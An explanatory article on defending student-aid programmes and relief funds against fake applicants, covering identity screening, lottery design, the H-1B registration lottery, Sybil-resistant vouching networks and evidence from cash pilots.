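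At the same event, Lemon-Strauss said his office was "comfortable" with how often colleges overrode its rejections, but Carrasco reports no number. An exact override rate, like a count of appeals, would still understate the errors. If colleges had overridden 1,000 of the 53,000 rejections, and only one in four wrongly rejected students had gone through the process, the office would have rejected 4,000 real students.

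The department probably has the data for a better estimate. Colleges reported what they found when they checked the forms flagged in the 2025 pilot, although an applicant who never answered could have been a fake applicant or a real student who gave up. Lemon-Strauss also said that his office would watch completion rates among groups in which it had rarely seen fraud. A drop in those rates after April 2026 would suggest that the screening was deterring real people.

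### Colleges pay for the mistakes

A college that pays aid to a ghost student must return the money to the government, even if the Education Department had not flagged the application and the college had no reason to suspect fraud. The College of Southern Nevada wrote off $7.4 million because of ghost students in autumn 2024.

The rule gives colleges a strong reason to look for fakes, and they can see things the department cannot, such as whether a student ever turns up. Federal Student Aid's *Best Practices for Institutions to Prevent FAFSA Fraud* (2026) recommends checking attendance before paying refunds. The College of Eastern Idaho, for example, confirms attendance in all courses during the first ten days if aid is not ready for the first payment. In suspicious cases, the University of Maryland Global Campus may ask for a photo identity document, a live selfie, a notarised form, proof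 of address, a birth certificate and a signed Social Security card. Chatbots can pass an attendance check in an online class, but a gang has to keep them running for longer before it gets paid. Real students also wait longer for money they may need for rent.

Making colleges liable also makes them too strict. Suppose a college receives $4,000 in aid for a student whose tuition is $1,000, and refunds the other $3,000 to the student. If the student is fake, the college must return the full $4,000, so it loses $3,000. If it turns away a real student, it loses only the $1,000 in tuition. To minimize its own losses, it should refuse anyone it thinks is more than 25% likely to be fake. If it also counted, say, $6,000 of harm to a real student who has to drop out, it would refuse only those more than 70% likely to be fake.

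Federal rules give flagged students a little protection by forbidding colleges to adopt a policy of refusing aid to those they have admitted. A college can still avoid the work of checking them by not admitting them. The department has also told college staff to expect few real students among the rejected. Staff know that it will look into colleges that override far more rejections than others, but nobody checks whether a college overrides too few.

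Congress may make the checks permanent. The No Aid for Ghost Students Act would require the department to screen every form for identity fraud and alert the applicant and the colleges if it flagged a form. The college would then have to verify the applicant in person or by live video before paying any aid. As Blake describes it, the bill would give colleges work that the automated camera check now does for many high-risk applicants. The House passed the bill by 249 votes to 172 on 10 June 2026. It was still before Congress at the end of November, and it will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

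### Proving that a person is unique

Federal Student Aid describes its camera check as matching an applicant to a document, and does not mention checking whether the same person has applied under other identities. Good Morning America published a picture of an applicant who had used multiple IDs to apply to a Maryland college.

The 2024 proposal for personhood credentials, by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, aims to limit this kind of repetition. An issuer, such as a government office, gives each person at most one credential, ideally after a check that software cannot pass, such as appearing in person. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing their name. Each website sees a pseudonym that stays the same each time that person returns, so it can detect a second application under the same credential. Different websites see different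 pseudonyms, so they cannot combine their records. The limit applies to each issuer separately, so a fund that accepted credentials from five issuers might pay one person five times.

World ID, whose backers include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is the best-known commercial version. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, turns the pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If none match, the person receives a credential on their phone. When the service opened in several US cities in May 2025, it had enrolled about 12 million people worldwide, fewer than one person in 600. A relief fund that required World ID would therefore turn away nearly everyone.

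Regulators have slowed World's spread. World had attracted many users by giving them cryptocurrency, but in January 2025 Brazil's data-protection authority banned payment for iris scans. In May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered the company to delete biometric data it had collected there. Governments may become more important issuers than World. A 2024 European Union law requires member states to offer their residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet must let holders prove a single fact, such as their age, without disclosing the rest. It does not by itself limit people to one account on each website, but it could support a credential that does.

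A proof of uniqueness, like other identity checks, does not show whether a claimant needs money. This is a serious gap for student aid, because the size of a grant depends on a named family's income, and the government cannot look up an anonymous credential in tax records.

The credential also doesn't show who is using it. In 2023 black-market sellers were offering World ID credentials for about $30, and the company confirmed several hundred cases in which one person's sign-up had ended up on someone else's phone. A gang that could rent credentials at that price would make plenty of profit on a $500 grant, but it would need a different real person for each claim. Under the entry formula, the example fund would attract about 30,000 rented identities at $30 each. Finding that many willing people is far harder than running software 30,000 times, and the rent would probably rise well before the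 gang had recruited them all.

World has since added a check that compares a selfie with the picture from the Orb. This stops a buyer from using a credential without the owner's help, but it does not stop an owner from taking the selfie, keeping a cut of the money and handing over the rest. The Nebraska defendant allegedly kept 30% for a similar service, which would be $150 of a $500 grant.

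## Running a lottery when one person can enter many times

A fund that screens its applicants may still have more eligible people than grants. The example fund has 3,000 eligible people and can pay 2,000. Ranking them by need would require evidence of income and losses that a private fund can rarely verify. Paying the first 2,000 to apply would favour people with free mornings and fast connections, and would favour software most. *Big Shoulders* (Stapleton, Abdul-Razzak and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation of a cash pilot in Chicago, reports that 70,000 applications for 5,000 places arrived on the first day. A lottery gives every eligible applicant the same chance, regardless of how quickly they apply.

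### What a ticket is worth to a thief

A lottery by itself does nothing to discourage fakes. With 50,000 applications in the example fund's draw, each has a 4% chance of winning $500. That is worth $20 on average, the same as an equal split would pay. A thief who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer one over the other, so the entry model gives 47,000 fakes in both cases.

The lottery changes who bears the risk. If each ticket has a 1 in 25 chance of winning, a thief with 1,000 fake identities can expect about 40 grants and will usually win between 28 and 52, while a real applicant with one ticket has a 96% chance of getting nothing.

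Otherwise honest people also have a reason to cheat. If only the 3,000 real people had applied, entering under a second name would raise a person's chance of winning at least one grant from 67% to 89%.

### Checking only the people drawn

The fund can draw first, check only the applications drawn, and draw a replacement for each one it rejects. Suppose its check stops 98% of fakes and wrongly refuses 5% of real people. Of the 50,000 applications, 2,850 real ones and 940 fakes would pass, or 7.6%, so the fund must check about 26,400 to fill 2,000 grants. Real people receive about 1,500 of the grants, or 75%, and each real applicant's chance recovers from 4% to about 50%.

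If the fund checked everybody and then drew from the 3,790 who passed, the same proportion of grants would go to real people as when it draws first, but drawing first takes about 23,600 fewer checks.

The share of applications the fund has to check equals the number of grants divided by the number of applicants who would pass. The fund therefore avoids most checks when many eligible people compete for few grants, and avoids none when there are enough grants for everyone who would pass.

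| Real applicants | Fakes | Share of fakes the check stops | Checks if the fund checks everyone | Checks if it draws first | Grants going to real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 98% | 3,000 | 2,100 | 100% |
| 3,000 | 47,000 | 98% | 50,000 | 26,400 | 75% |
| 3,000 | 47,000 | 99.8% | 50,000 | 34,000 | 97% |
| 30,000 | 47,000 | 98% | 77,000 | 5,200 | 97% |
| 1,800 | 47,000 | 99.8% | 48,800 | 48,800 | 95% |

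The second and third rows show that a better check means checking more applicants, because fewer fakes pass and use up grants. In the last row, only about 1,800 applicants would pass, so the fund checks the whole list and still has money left over.

An expensive check is more affordable if the fund does it after the draw. Inviting the claimants it draws to an office costs almost nothing, and most of the fakes will not turn up. Of the 26,400 claimants drawn, only about 1,600 are real, and they travel knowing that they will almost certainly be paid. If the fund interviewed everyone before the draw, all 3,000 real claimants would have to travel, and a third or more would go home with nothing.

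The applications drawn are a random sample of the whole pool, so checking them lets the fund estimate how many applications in the pool are fake, as long as the check can recognise fakes.

But drawing first also lets thieves postpone their costs. Suppose it costs $1 to fill in a form under a false name and $19 more to forge the documents. If the fund requires documents from everyone, each fake costs $20. If it requires them only from the applicants it draws, about 53% in this case, a fake costs about $11 on average. The fund may save on checks but attract more fake entries. It can limit this by running cheap tests, such as matching bank accounts and phone numbers, on every application before the draw.

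Each round of rejections also takes time. A fund that gives people two weeks to respond and draws replacements in small batches could take months to fill its grants. It is better to invite a large group at once, in an order fixed at the start.

### What to settle before the draw

The fund should close the list of entries before anyone can know the random numbers. Otherwise a thief who knows the numbers and the method could test a million invented names and submit only those that win. An insider could also add a few winning names late.

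One remedy is for the fund to publish a digital fingerprint of the closed list, a short code that would change if anyone altered an entry. The fund then takes its randomness from a public source that nobody controls, such as a national lottery result on a date announced in advance. A published formula uses that result to rank every application, and staff work down the ranking. Anyone with the list can repeat the calculation, though the fund may have to replace names with code numbers to protect applicants' privacy.

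The single ranking also determines who replaces a rejected winner, so staff can't choose the replacement. The fund should decide beforehand how long a winner has to respond, what evidence is enough and when it will stop drawing, because staff who have rejected 20,000 applications and still have grants to give away will be tempted to relax the check.

### The H-1B visa lottery

The US lottery for H-1B visas is a good natural experiment on duplicate entries. The visa lets employers hire foreign workers for jobs that normally require a degree. Congress caps new visas at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from US universities. In 2020, employers began registering candidates online, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services began drawing lots among the registrations.

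In the H-1B visa lottery, an employer could register a person only once, but any number of employers could register the same person, and each registration was a separate entry. According to the totals in USCIS's *H-1B Electronic Registration Process*, people with more than one eligible registration accounted for 10% of the registrations for the 2021 fiscal year and 54% of those for 2024. USCIS selected about a quarter of the 2024 registrations, so a person with one registration had about a 25% chance of being selected and a person with four had about a 68% chance.

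For the 2025 round, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees USCIS, changed the lottery to select people instead of registrations (DHS, 2024). Each person now enters once, identified by a passport or travel document, no matter how many employers register them. If USCIS draws that person, all of those employers may apply for the visa, so a worker with two real job offers keeps both.

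| Fiscal year | Eligible registrations | Of these, for people with more than one | Distinct people | Registrations per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 758,994 | 408,891 | about 446,000 | 1.70 |
| 2025 | 470,342 | 47,314 | about 442,000 | 1.06 |
| 2026 | 343,981 | 7,828 | about 339,000 | 1.01 |

Registrations fell by 38% in one year, while the number of distinct people hardly changed (USCIS, 2024). So almost all of the drop came from fewer extra entries for people who were already in the draw. The registration fee can't explain the drop, because it was still $10 that year.

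Fear of punishment may explain part of the drop in entries. USCIS had investigated suspected collusion in the two previous rounds, refused or revoked visas and referred cases for prosecution, and it credits both the investigations and the new rule. Either would have cut the extra entries without reducing the number of people entered, so the totals do not show how much each contributed.

Registrations fell by another 27% for 2026, when the fee rose to $215, but this time mostly because employers registered fewer people. The number of distinct people dropped by 23%. If it had stayed at 442,000, the further decline in registrations per person would have reduced the total by only about 5%. The higher fee is an obvious reason for the drop in people, but employers' demand for foreign workers may also have weakened, so the fee reduced the number of people by at most 23%.

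DHS had proposed to ban related companies from registering the same person, but left the ban out of the 2024 rule, noting that extra registrations should no longer improve anyone's chances under that rule.

A relief fund can also draw people instead of applications, but this will be much harder for it to do. The H-1B entrants were real people with government-issued passports whom several employers had entered. The registration form is a weak check, since it asks only for the passport's details. An invented passport number is useless because the winner has to enter the United States on the same passport, whereas a thief who wins a cash grant online never has to appear at a border.

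DHS originally proposed accepting only passports, which could have excluded some refugees and stateless people. It added travel documents after commenters raised their cases. Honest mistakes can also invalidate entries. If one employer accidentally registers somebody twice and doesn't notice before the deadline, USCIS cancels both registrations. It lists double entry as one of the two most common errors.

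A relief fund should not copy that penalty. Applicants who are unsure whether a form went through will often send it again, and a fund that cancelled every duplicate would refuse them all. A thief could also get a real applicant disqualified by entering under the same name. Keeping one entry per person removes the advantage of entering twice without punishing anyone, although when a thief has used someone's name, the fund must still find out which applicant is real.

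### How Chicago and San Diego drew their winners

Chicago's pilot paid 5,000 low-income residents $500 a month for a year. More than 700,000 people were probably eligible, and over 176,000 applied in three weeks in spring 2022. GiveDirectly, which administered the pilot, wanted a short form, so applicants without documents could sign a statement about their identity, address or income instead. Two-thirds of applicants did so for at least one of the three.

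AidKit, the pilot's software company, removed duplicate households, and staff then checked applications in random order until they had about 12,000 that appeared eligible. (The City of Chicago's *Chicago Resilient Communities Pilot Receives Over 176,000 Applications* (2022) gave the planned number as roughly 13,000.) GiveDirectly fully reviewed this group's documents, and University of Chicago researchers then drew the 5,000 winners and a waiting list from it. Winners who had only signed a statement about their identity or address had to provide evidence, online or in person, before they were paid.

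Staff thus avoided fully reviewing more than 90% of the applications. They could have reviewed even fewer, but the researchers needed a large comparison group of eligible people who had not won.

Each applicant received a random number when they submitted the form. This is safe only if applicants can't see their numbers. Otherwise, software could resubmit the form until it got a good one.

About 10% of the people offered a place did not enrol, mostly because staff could not reach them. Older people were far more likely to be among them, and homeless people somewhat more likely. Some had changed their phone number, and others had listed the number of a relative who took the offer for a scam. A lottery that sends winners one text message with a short deadline will lose many of the same people. Stapleton and colleagues don't estimate how many applicants were fake, so the pilot is better evidence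 about cost and access than about fraud.

San Diego County did more of its screening before the draw but left the thorough check until afterwards. County of San Diego's *Evaluation of the Recovery Action Fund for Tomorrow Program* (2026) reports that more than 20,000 people applied for one-time payments of $4,000. They had to submit proof of income and complete an application and survey that took about an hour. The charity running the programme removed duplicates and people from the same household, and 9,546 applicants entered the draw. It later found another 29 duplicate records.

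The first draw, in June 2023, picked 2,250 people and a waiting list of 675. So many were ineligible, didn't reply or declined that the county held a second draw in October. In all, it offered payments to 3,766 people and paid 2,243, or 60%. The evaluation does not separate fake applicants from people who missed a message or lacked a document, so the other 40% is not a fraud rate.

Chicago had paid everyone by the end of August, little more than three months after applications closed. San Diego was still making payments in December, and made one more in February, partly because the charity could not pay everyone at once. Checking before the final draw probably helped Chicago, because most of its winners were then ready to be paid.

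San Diego's waiting list was 30% as long as its list of winners. With a waiting list of that proportion, the example fund would have 2,600 names, and its check would pass fewer than 200 of them. When most applicants may be fake, the fund therefore needs to rank everyone who applied.

### Extra tickets for people in greater need

A plain lottery gives someone who has lost a home the same chance as someone who has lost a fence, so some programmes give certain applicants better odds. In San Diego, people at risk of homelessness had a 61% chance of selection, families 41% and older people without dependants 27%. With $4,000 at stake, presenting a fake applicant as at risk of homelessness rather than as an older person without dependants would raise its average value from $1,080 to $2,440, before any check.

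The county asked people selected from the group with the best odds for evidence such as an eviction notice, a record of late rent or a letter from a community organisation. Only 506 of the 9,517 people in the draw were in that group, so there was no sign that large numbers of people had claimed to belong to it to improve their odds. AI has since made such letters easier to forge.

Suppose the example fund gives two tickets each to the 1,500 real applicants in greatest need and one each to the other 1,500, without verifying any claims. All 47,000 fakes would claim the greater need. The neediest real people would still have about a 4% chance, as in a plain lottery, and everyone else's chance would fall to about 2%.

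Chicago instead reserved a fixed share of places for each group, with 44.5% going to people below the poverty line in the poorer neighbourhoods. Reserved places limit the damage from fakes to the group they join, but fakes will join the group the fund most wants to help. If the example fund kept 1,000 grants for the 1,500 neediest and all the fakes claimed to be among them, the neediest would have a 2% chance and the rest 67%. It is therefore safer to base extra chances on something the fund can look up itself. Chicago could do this for public housing residents, whose identification numbers it checked with the housing authority.

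The H-1B lottery is now weighted too. For the 2027 round, DHS (2025) introduced a rule that enters each person between one and four times, depending on the wage level of the job. Nobody can win twice, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, and National Law Review (2026) confirms that USCIS still counts people, not registrations. Registrations from extra employers therefore don't improve a person's chances, but overstating the wage level can give them up to four times as many entries.

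SHRM (2026), an association of human-resources professionals, reported that registrations fell by 38.5% in that round, to 211,600. The weights may have discouraged employers with low-paid jobs, but a new $100,000 fee on certain visa petitions was also in force during registration. A court struck down the fee only in June 2026, according to Ogletree Deakins (2026), another law firm. The fall is therefore weak evidence of whether weighted lotteries attract or discourage false claims.

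### Households and groups as single entries

A fund may treat a household as one entrant, or let relatives apply together so that they all win or all lose. How people will cheat then depends on the rule for tickets and payments.

Giving a group one ticket but paying every member encourages people to invent members. In the example fund, with no other fakes, someone who added twenty imaginary relatives would have a two-in-three chance of 21 grants, which raises their average payout from $333 to about $7,000. Giving each household one ticket and one grant encourages households to split. A couple who pose as two households raise their chance of at least one grant from 67% to 89%. Giving each member a ticket and a grant removes the reason to merge or split, but an invented member still brings in as much money as any other fake identity.

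A fund that enforces one entry per household needs a way to recognise households. Matching addresses catches careless cheats, but a thief with a list of real addresses can use a different one each time. Address matching is also likely to wrongly refuse people who share a shelter, a motel or a relative's flat. About one in six people in San Diego's draw lived in a place like that or had no shelter at all.

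## Letting people vouch for claimants

Forty applications from one address could come from a crowded shelter or a single fraudster. Staff in a distant office may be unable to tell which, but someone who works at the shelter can. Many funds therefore let a person they already trust, such as an employee of a local charity, confirm that a claimant is real. This works because a fraudster who uses software to invent a thousand applicants in an afternoon still has to get a real person to vouch for each one.

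### Limiting fakes by their links to real people

Computer scientists model vouching as a network in which each identity is a dot and a line joins two identities whose owners trust each other. Real people form one region and fakes another. A gang can draw as many lines as it likes among its own fakes, but a line joins the two regions only where a real person has come to trust someone in the gang. In *SybilGuard*, Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2008) call the lines between regions attack edges. A gang that has fooled 20 people has 20 attack edges, whether it runs 50 fakes or 50,000.

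SybilGuard uses this bottleneck to limit how many fakes get in. Each member randomly chooses a permanent rule for passing messages on. For example, whatever arrives from Ana always goes to Dev, and whatever arrives from Ben always goes to Ana. Messages from different friends always go out to different friends. A message that follows these rules for a set number of steps traces a random route. Once two routes cross the same link in the same direction, they follow the same path from then on.

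A newcomer sends their name along such a route, and the members on it record the name and its step number. A member who wants to check the newcomer sends out a route and accepts the newcomer if the two routes meet. Routes from two real people usually meet. In a community of 3,000, two routes that each reach 55 members at random have about a 63% chance of sharing at least one member. At 110 members each, the chance is about 98%.

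Routes from fakes must cross an attack edge to reach anyone real. Suppose routes are five steps long and a gang's only attack edge leads to a woman named Rosa. Every route from the gang to a real person goes through her, and her rule sends them all along the same path. The routes differ only in how many steps they have taken, and the members along that path keep one name for each step number, so a thousand fakes compete for five places. With three attack edges, the gang would get at most 15 places.

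Useful routes have to be much longer than five steps. In a simulated network of a million people, they were about 2,000 steps long, so each attack edge let in nearly 2,000 fakes. Above about 15,000 attack edges, the number of fakes was unlimited because too many real people's routes entered the gang's region.

In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues reduced the number of fakes accepted to about 10 for each link between a real member and a fake. Members send out many short routes instead of a long one, and only the last link of each route counts. The checker accepts a newcomer who has registered at a link where one of the checker's own routes ended. Short routes give the gang far fewer places to register. Some of the checker's routes still end among the fakes, so the checker also counts the newcomers admitted at each link and refuses more at any link that has admitted far more than average.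 The paper proves that no defence relying on the same property of networks can do much better.

With 10 fakes per attack edge, a gang with 20 attack edges could get about 200 fakes into the example fund. If only the 3,000 real people apply, a claim is worth $333, so ten fakes that cost $20 each to make would bring in a profit of about $3,100 per edge. The defence keeps gangs out only if befriending or bribing a real member costs them at least that much.

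### What real social networks look like

These limits assume that a short random route mixes, meaning that where it ends no longer depends on where it started. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim tested this assumption on real networks in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs*. SybilLimit's experiments had used routes of 10 to 15 steps. In a network of physicists who had written papers together, and in the energy company Enron's email network, routes needed 200 to 400 steps to come reasonably close to mixing. On the blogging site LiveJournal, they needed 1,500 or more. People who know each other in person tend to form close-knit groups, and routes take a long time to leave them.

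Yu replied in *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* that this measure describes the worst starting point in a network, and that most members fare better. But Yu also explained that the number of fakes admitted grows in proportion to route length. The table applies this to the example fund, for a gang with 20 attack edges. The SybilGuard row scales the million-person result down to 3,000 people.

| Defence | Fakes per attack edge | Fakes admitted | Real people's share of the money |
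|---|---|---|---|
| None, with fakes at $20 each | No limit | 47,000 | 6% |
| SybilGuard | About 110 | 2,200 | 58% |
| SybilLimit | About 10 | 200 | 94% |
| SybilLimit with routes 20 times longer | About 200 | 4,000 | 43% |

The tests that favoured SybilLimit had also removed everyone with fewer than five links, which in some networks is more than half the members. Yu defended this by arguing that a system can ask each new user to make five links, and that people with fewer can still use the service even though others won't accept them. In a relief fund, however, the people with few links are claimants, who need others to accept them in order to get aid.

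Attack edges may not be scarce either. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues studied about 660,000 fake accounts that the Chinese social network Renren had caught. Real users accepted 26% of the fakes' friend requests, compared with 79% of those from ordinary users. More than 70% of the fakes had no link to another fake. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes with some 9.8 million links to real users, or about 155 each, so a defence that looks for a bottleneck between fake and real users would not find one there.

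Accepting a friend request on Renren took one click, and Yu had warned that such online friendships are too weak for the purpose. SybilLimit requires each pair of friends to agree on a secret password outside the system, for example by phone. The Renren result is therefore evidence against using social-media contacts as vouches, but it is little evidence about neighbours who have known each other for years.

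A relief fund is also vulnerable because it makes one decision for everybody. In SybilLimit, every member judges newcomers separately, so a gang that concentrates its attack edges around one member fools only that member and a few others. If a fund relies on a handful of partner charities, a gang knows whose trust it needs to win.

### What a voucher can know

*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that social trust solves the wrong problem. Friends can agree on who Charlie is without knowing whether Charlie has another identity elsewhere. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Foundation for Genuine Global Identities*, make the same difficulty precise by defining four pledges, which they call sureties, of increasing strength:

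- The other person controls this digital identity.
- The other person created it, and did not take it from someone else.
- It is the first identity that person declared.
- The person has never declared another and never will.

The other person can prove control of the identity by signing a message, and could use a time-stamped video to show that they created it. But Shahaf and colleagues accept that nobody can reasonably prove the last two claims, so the voucher has to trust the person's word on them.

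A landlady can tell a relief fund that her tenant exists and lost his belongings in the flood, but not whether he has also applied from his brother's address. Vouching therefore helps a fund confirm that claimants are real and in need, but the fund still has to check for duplicate claims.

The currency Ğ1 has relied on vouching for years. It pays its members a kind of basic income, so a fake member would collect money indefinitely. A newcomer needs certifications from five members who know them, and each member can give at most 100. The newcomer must also be within five steps of at least 80% of the best-connected members. In *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, Isenmann (2025) calculated that five colluding members could in theory add about 20 billion fakes if all the best-connected members had certified the colluders.

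On the real network of April 2020, which had 2,590 members, a simple attack by five random members would typically have added about 100 fake identities, though a few groups could have added about 1,500. A cleverer attack would add more, but members must wait five days between certifications, so each would need about 16 months to give out 100. Isenmann notes that the rules cannot distinguish five colluders from five honest people welcoming newcomers, so any limit that stops the colluders also slows honest growth.

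A relief fund has no reason to let anyone vouch for 100 people. If it requires two vouches per claimant and lets each person give four, two people colluding can add only four fakes. The fund also has to stop newly accepted claimants from vouching, or the fakes could admit more fakes without end, as Douceur showed.

### When selling a vouch pays

A voucher who risks nothing has no reason to refuse a bribe. Suppose a fake costs c to make and wins a grant of G once it has k vouches. The gang can then afford to pay its vouchers up to G − c between them. If the fund discovers a fake with probability p and then fines each voucher F, a voucher will want more than pF for the risk. The two sides cannot agree on a price if

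kpF > G − c.

For a $500 grant and a $20 fake, the fines for all the vouchers of one fake must add up to more than $480/p.

| Chance of discovering the fake | Fine needed with one voucher | Fine needed for each of three vouchers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $480 | $160 |
| 50% | $960 | $320 |
| 20% | $2,400 | $800 |
| 5% | $9,600 | $3,200 |

A fund that audits one claim in twenty is on the bottom line at best. Few people who live near a flood could pay $9,600, or even $3,200, and the fine would not deter people with nothing to lose.

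*Sybil-Resilient Coin Minting* (Poupko, Shapiro and Talmon, 2020) proposes a fine for a digital currency that pays each member one coin per period. When the community exposes a fake member, the people who vouched for it lose two coins for every coin it received. Half the fine replaces what the fake took, and the other half can reward whoever exposed it. Someone who created a fake to expose it would therefore break even at best.

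The proposal assumes that the community eventually exposes every fake, which is reasonable for members who keep taking part. The fine comes out of the vouchers' future payments, so nobody has to collect it. With a one-off grant, however, the fake disappears after the payment, and the voucher may have no further payments to lose. In the example fund, the rule would fine the vouchers $1,000 per fake, which would deter them only if the fund discovered at least 48% of fakes.

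A fund can also punish people who vouch for fake claimants by taking away their standing, for instance by refusing their future vouches and applications. But a person can lose their standing only once. If that standing is worth $1,000 to them and a gang will pay up to $480 per vouch, they would lose money by selling two vouches but can profit by selling three, even if they are certain to be caught. A fund that uses this penalty therefore also needs to cap the number of vouches each person can make.

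Fines can also deter honest people from vouching. If a fine is just large enough to stop a sale to a gang, a single voucher loses $480 on average for each fake they endorse. Someone who is 99% sure of a neighbour would therefore lose $4.80 on average by vouching, but someone who is 90% sure of a family that moved in last month would lose $48. The family may be genuine and still find nobody willing to vouch for them. Poupko and colleagues treat everyone who endorses a fake as guilty, including people the gang tricked, and leave it to the community to handle hard cases.

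### Paying people to bring in others

Relief funds that struggle to reach people in need may want to reward referrals. If the example fund paid $20 for each person referred, someone who spent $20 creating a fake claimant could recover the full cost by referring it, before the fake won any aid.

Rules that pay along a chain of referrals have a similar flaw. Suppose a company offers $100 to whoever solves a problem and half as much to the person who referred them. A solver who joins under one name gets $100, but one who first joins under a false name and then refers themselves collects $150. The company can remove this gain by shrinking the prize as the chain grows, so that two names also collect $100 in total, with $67 for the solver and $33 for the referrer.

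But the smaller prizes give real people a reason to hide that others helped. Three people on a chain now get $44, $22 and $11, or about $78 between them. If one of them claimed to have found the answer alone, the three could share $100. *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks* (Tang and Zhang, 2023) proves that, for chains of three or more, no rule can pay everyone on the chain something while making both false names and this kind of collusion unprofitable.

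Choosing winners partly at random helps in auctions where bidders recruit other bidders. Earlier rules that protected these auctions against false names could do arbitrarily badly at getting the item to somebody who valued it highly. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives later bidders a chance of winning that depends on how far they outbid everyone before them, and bidders still gain nothing from false names. In an example with four bidders, who value the item at 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, the winner values it at 0.72 on average, compared with 0.2 under older rules. The result is of little help to a relief fund, because a fake applicant who wins receives money instead of having to pay for an item. It is safer to pay outreach workers by the hour.

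### Proof of Humanity, BrightID and Idena

Several online registers use these ideas to certify that each account belongs to one person. Gitcoin has accepted some of these certifications as evidence that donors in its grant rounds are real.

Proof of Humanity asks an applicant for a short video and a deposit, and then a vouch from someone already on the register. Anyone may challenge the entry before it becomes final, and Kleros, an online jury system, settles disputes. Poupko and colleagues observed that one voucher seemed to be enough. They also found that when the jurors decide a person is a duplicate or doesn't exist, the register sometimes removes everyone who vouched for the entry, which they considered harsher than their own fine. The video was stronger evidence when the system started in 2021 than it is now. A challenger who suspects that a convincing video is synthetic has to prove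 it to jurors who see only the same recording.

BrightID relies on the network of links between its users, many of whom first connect on group video calls. It therefore depends on fake accounts having few links to real users, which was not the case on Renren, and on call hosts recognising a face that has appeared before under another name.

Idena asks all its members to solve puzzles at the same moment, the kind of test that Douceur's theory recommends. But the test does not show who controls the accounts afterwards. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman found in *Compressed to 0* (2024) that a small number of operators had gained control of many Idena accounts by paying other people to take the tests. The puzzles were also meant to be hard for software, but that advantage shrinks as AI models improve.

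*A Bounty to make Polkadot Sybil-Resilient*, a funding proposal for the Polkadot blockchain, argues that no such system can maximise size, decentralisation and resistance to fakes at once. *De-SyRIS* (Ľaš, Homoliak and Mariani, 2026) proposes combining face checks between acquaintances with software that analyses the network of these checks. This makes a borrowed account harder to use, although two dishonest acquaintances could still confirm each other.

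### Community groups and volunteers

Aid groups have used a simpler form of vouching on a larger scale. *The Cash Assistance Implementation Playbook* (Hattersley, Reshamwala and colleagues, 2021) describes how the US National Domestic Workers Alliance paid more than $30 million to about 50,000 people during the pandemic. Members of the alliance's more than 60 affiliated groups received single-use access codes, and nobody could submit the form without one. The alliance then ran a fraud check before paying.

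Such codes limit the damage each group can do. If the example fund gave 50 codes to each of 60 local groups, a dishonest organiser could pass at most 50 fakes and take $25,000. Fakes without a code could not enter, however easy they were to make. The fund would need to choose the groups well and guard the codes, which fraudsters could steal or buy. Vouching also does not protect payments on their way to recipients, and thieves stole some of the debit cards the alliance had posted.

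Outreach through groups that people already know also helps bring in real applicants. Some organisations in the playbook lost 30% to 50% of applicants because people thought the offer was a scam, and found that this outreach helped.

One Fair Wage, which campaigns for restaurant workers, took applications on a public website and received hundreds of thousands. About 1,000 volunteers screened them, asking for a pay stub and the name of a manager. The organisation later wanted a faster method that would not deter undocumented workers or depend on the word of employers who had underpaid them. AI has since weakened this kind of screening, because software can now pose as the manager on the phone.

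Online appeals for families in Gaza are harder for volunteers to vouch for. GoFundMe does not pay out in Gaza, so a relative or friend abroad usually collects the donations and has to find a way to send them on. Volunteers have compiled lists of appeals they consider genuine, including a public spreadsheet from a group called Operation Olive Branch. Most donors do not know anyone who knows the family, so they may have only a volunteer's judgement to rely on.

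A volunteer who talks to a family by video and finds someone who knew them before the war has much better evidence than one who only looks for copied photographs. Even then, the volunteer has to trust the person abroad who holds the money. Families without a relative abroad or a phone connection cannot get onto a list. A real mother who sends the same plea to hundreds of strangers also looks much like a spammer.

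### When villagers decide who is poor

Local people can also judge need. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee, Hanna, Olken and Tobias, 2012) tested this ability in 640 Indonesian villages, where the government was giving poor households a one-time payment of about $3. In some villages, officials used a means test that predicted each household's spending from its assets. In others, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. A third group of villages combined the two methods.

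When poverty was defined as spending less than $2 a day per person, the means test misclassified about 30% of households and the village meetings about 33%. Residents were still more satisfied with the meetings, which drew about 60% fewer complaints. Villagers seem to have judged poverty by a family's ability to earn as well as its spending. Their rankings became less accurate as the evening went on, so a long list is a burden on the people judging it.

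The researchers looked for favouritism by inviting only local leaders to some meetings and the whole community to others. They found no sign that leaders steered the money to their relatives. That is encouraging for a fund that relies on local committees, but leaders might behave differently with $500 at stake.

Fabricated claimants would have had almost no chance in the villages, because everyone at the meeting knew who lived there. A fund could use such a meeting to strike out names that nobody recognises. This would work much less well in a city block or in a camp where people arrived last week.

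### Newcomers and artificial friends

Vouching can help people whom document checks shut out. Shahaf and colleagues cite an estimate that about a billion people have no identity documents. But vouching shuts out others. Refugees may have left behind everyone who could vouch for them, and someone whose neighbours dislike them may find nobody to sign. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites an older economic result that when new names are easy to create, communities have to distrust every newcomer, including the honest ones. A fund that accepts vouches therefore needs another way in, such as an in-person interview.

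AI may also make trust easier to gain. Yu suggested in 2011 that software could find strong friendships online by looking for pairs who chat regularly, discuss private matters or talk by video. A language model can now chat regularly and discuss private matters with thousands of people at once.

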